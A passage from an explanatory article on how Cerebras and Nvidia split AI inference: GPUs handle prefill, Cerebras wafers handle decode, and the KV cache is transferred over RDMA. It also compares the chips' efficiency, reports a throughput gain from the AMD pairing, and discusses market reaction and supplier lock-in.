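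The cache then has to cross the network. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) explains that KVPortal, a Cerebras program hosted on the GPUs, sends it over Ethernet by remote direct memory access, which lets one machine write straight into another's memory without either machine's main processor copying the data. If the model occupies four wafers, each receives the cache for its own layers. The transfer takes about 16 milliseconds, as in the earlier example of a returning user.

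The CS-3s now write the answer one token at a time, reading the weights and the cache from their own memory. If the answer is a command, the agent runs it and sends back the result, which Dynamo again directs to the GPUs. To process the result, the GPUs also need the cache for the tokens that the CS-3s wrote. The CS-3s can send back this cache, which is only about 42 megabytes for an answer of 415 tokens, or the GPUs can recompute it.

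Both sides must hold a full copy of the same model, because one model can't use another's cache. The GPUs can do this easily, since each rack has 20 terabytes of memory.

The network is the weak point. The 16-millisecond figure holds only if nothing else is using the connection, and GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) points out that a congested link or a busy group of decode machines can use up the time the split is meant to save. Long prompts benefit most from fast prefill, but they also produce the largest caches to transfer. The extra step may not be worthwhile for a very short prompt.

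### Why each chip gets the half it does

Voltgrid News gives the power and memory of each rack, so the racks can be compared per kilowatt. The arithmetic row uses the B200's 16-bit speed for each GB300 GPU and Xie and colleagues' estimate for the WSE-3.

| Per kilowatt | GB300 NVL72 (135 kW) | Rack of two CS-3s (55 kW) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2 petaflops | 0.57 petaflops | Nvidia, 2 times |
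| Memory | 148 GB | 1.6 GB | Nvidia, 90 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.3 TB/s | 764 TB/s | Cerebras, 180 times |

Prefill mostly needs arithmetic and decode mostly needs memory bandwidth, so each rack gets the work it does more efficiently. The GPUs' large memory can also store the caches of users who are reading or thinking, which leaves the wafers' small memory for users who are waiting for text.

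Separating the two stages also stops them from interfering with each other. When one machine does both, a long new prompt can interrupt answers it is already writing for other users. Cerebras gives the example of a service where the typical delay is half a second but the slowest 5% of requests take three seconds or more, and attributes the difference to such interruptions. The idea predates this partnership. GeekRadar cites DistServe, a 2024 study in which using separate machines for each stage helped a service meet its targets for both the first token and later ones.

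The best evidence for the benefit comes from Cerebras machines paired with AMD's GPUs. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) reports that Cerebras switched one of its public gpt-oss-120B services to this arrangement on November 14. The service then produced five times as many tokens per megawatt, at the same speed for each user.

If nothing else changed, the wafers must have been spending at least 80% of their time processing prompts (prefill), because they would have to give up that much work to generate five times as much output. The true share would be higher, because the GPUs use electricity too. Such a share is plausible for agents, which send long contexts and often get back short commands. But the result comes from one model on one afternoon, and a service with short prompts and long answers would gain much less. If prefill took 30% of the time, the gain would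 be at most 1.4-fold.

Nvidia and Cerebras claim that their own pairing delivers more throughput per megawatt, but when they announced it they did not say how much more, give a speed or name a customer. They said installations in customers' data centers had begun and the service would be available on Cerebras' cloud by the end of the year. Cerebras shares rose about 26% that day, after closing the day before at 46% below their offering price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Cerebras shares surge 26% on Nvidia partnership* (2026).

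### Replacing Nvidia, or working beside it

Cerebras and Nvidia once offered competing approaches to AI computing (Peddie, *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job*, 2026). Inquisitr's *Cerebras shares jump more than 19% on multiyear AI inference deal* (2026) quotes Barron's as saying that Cerebras had turned its biggest threat into an ally. As a result, a customer such as OpenAI that buys more from Cerebras may also be buying more from Nvidia.

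How much more depends on the mix of racks, which the companies have not published. With one GB300 rack for every four racks of CS-3s, Nvidia's part would draw 135 of 355 kilowatts, or 38%. OpenAI has not said whether it will use the combined system, but it said in February that GPUs and Cerebras could be combined for single workloads. Talpade names Codex among the applications that need more fast capacity. Cerebras plans to use disaggregated inference across hundreds of megawatts by the end of 2027.

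Those GPUs do not have to come from Nvidia. In March, Cerebras announced a similar arrangement with Amazon, in which Trainium chips handle prefill. Amazon offers it only through its own cloud service, Bedrock (Amazon, 2026). Cerebras also announced an arrangement with AMD before the one with Nvidia. Of the three, only the AMD pairing has a published result from a working service. Cerebras argues that splitting the job lets different chips compete at each stage, so no single company controls the whole system.

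By the same argument, Cerebras is exposed to competition, because Nvidia can pair its GPUs with its Groq-based chips and sell the hardware for both prefill and decode. A large buyer could get better terms from each supplier by threatening to give prefill to AMD or decode to Nvidia. OpenAI is better placed to do this than most buyers, since it already has agreements with all three companies and its engineers have run Ultrafast on both kinds of hardware.

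Some of the plans for 2027 could make it harder to switch away from Nvidia. The roadmap pairs Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks with Cerebras' CS-4 and CS-5, and Nvidia says the companies are also exploring NVLink Fusion, which connects other firms' chips through Nvidia's own high-speed links. Faster links would speed up the cache transfer, but a data center that relied on Nvidia's links could not easily swap its Nvidia racks for AMD's, whereas the present design uses ordinary Ethernet.
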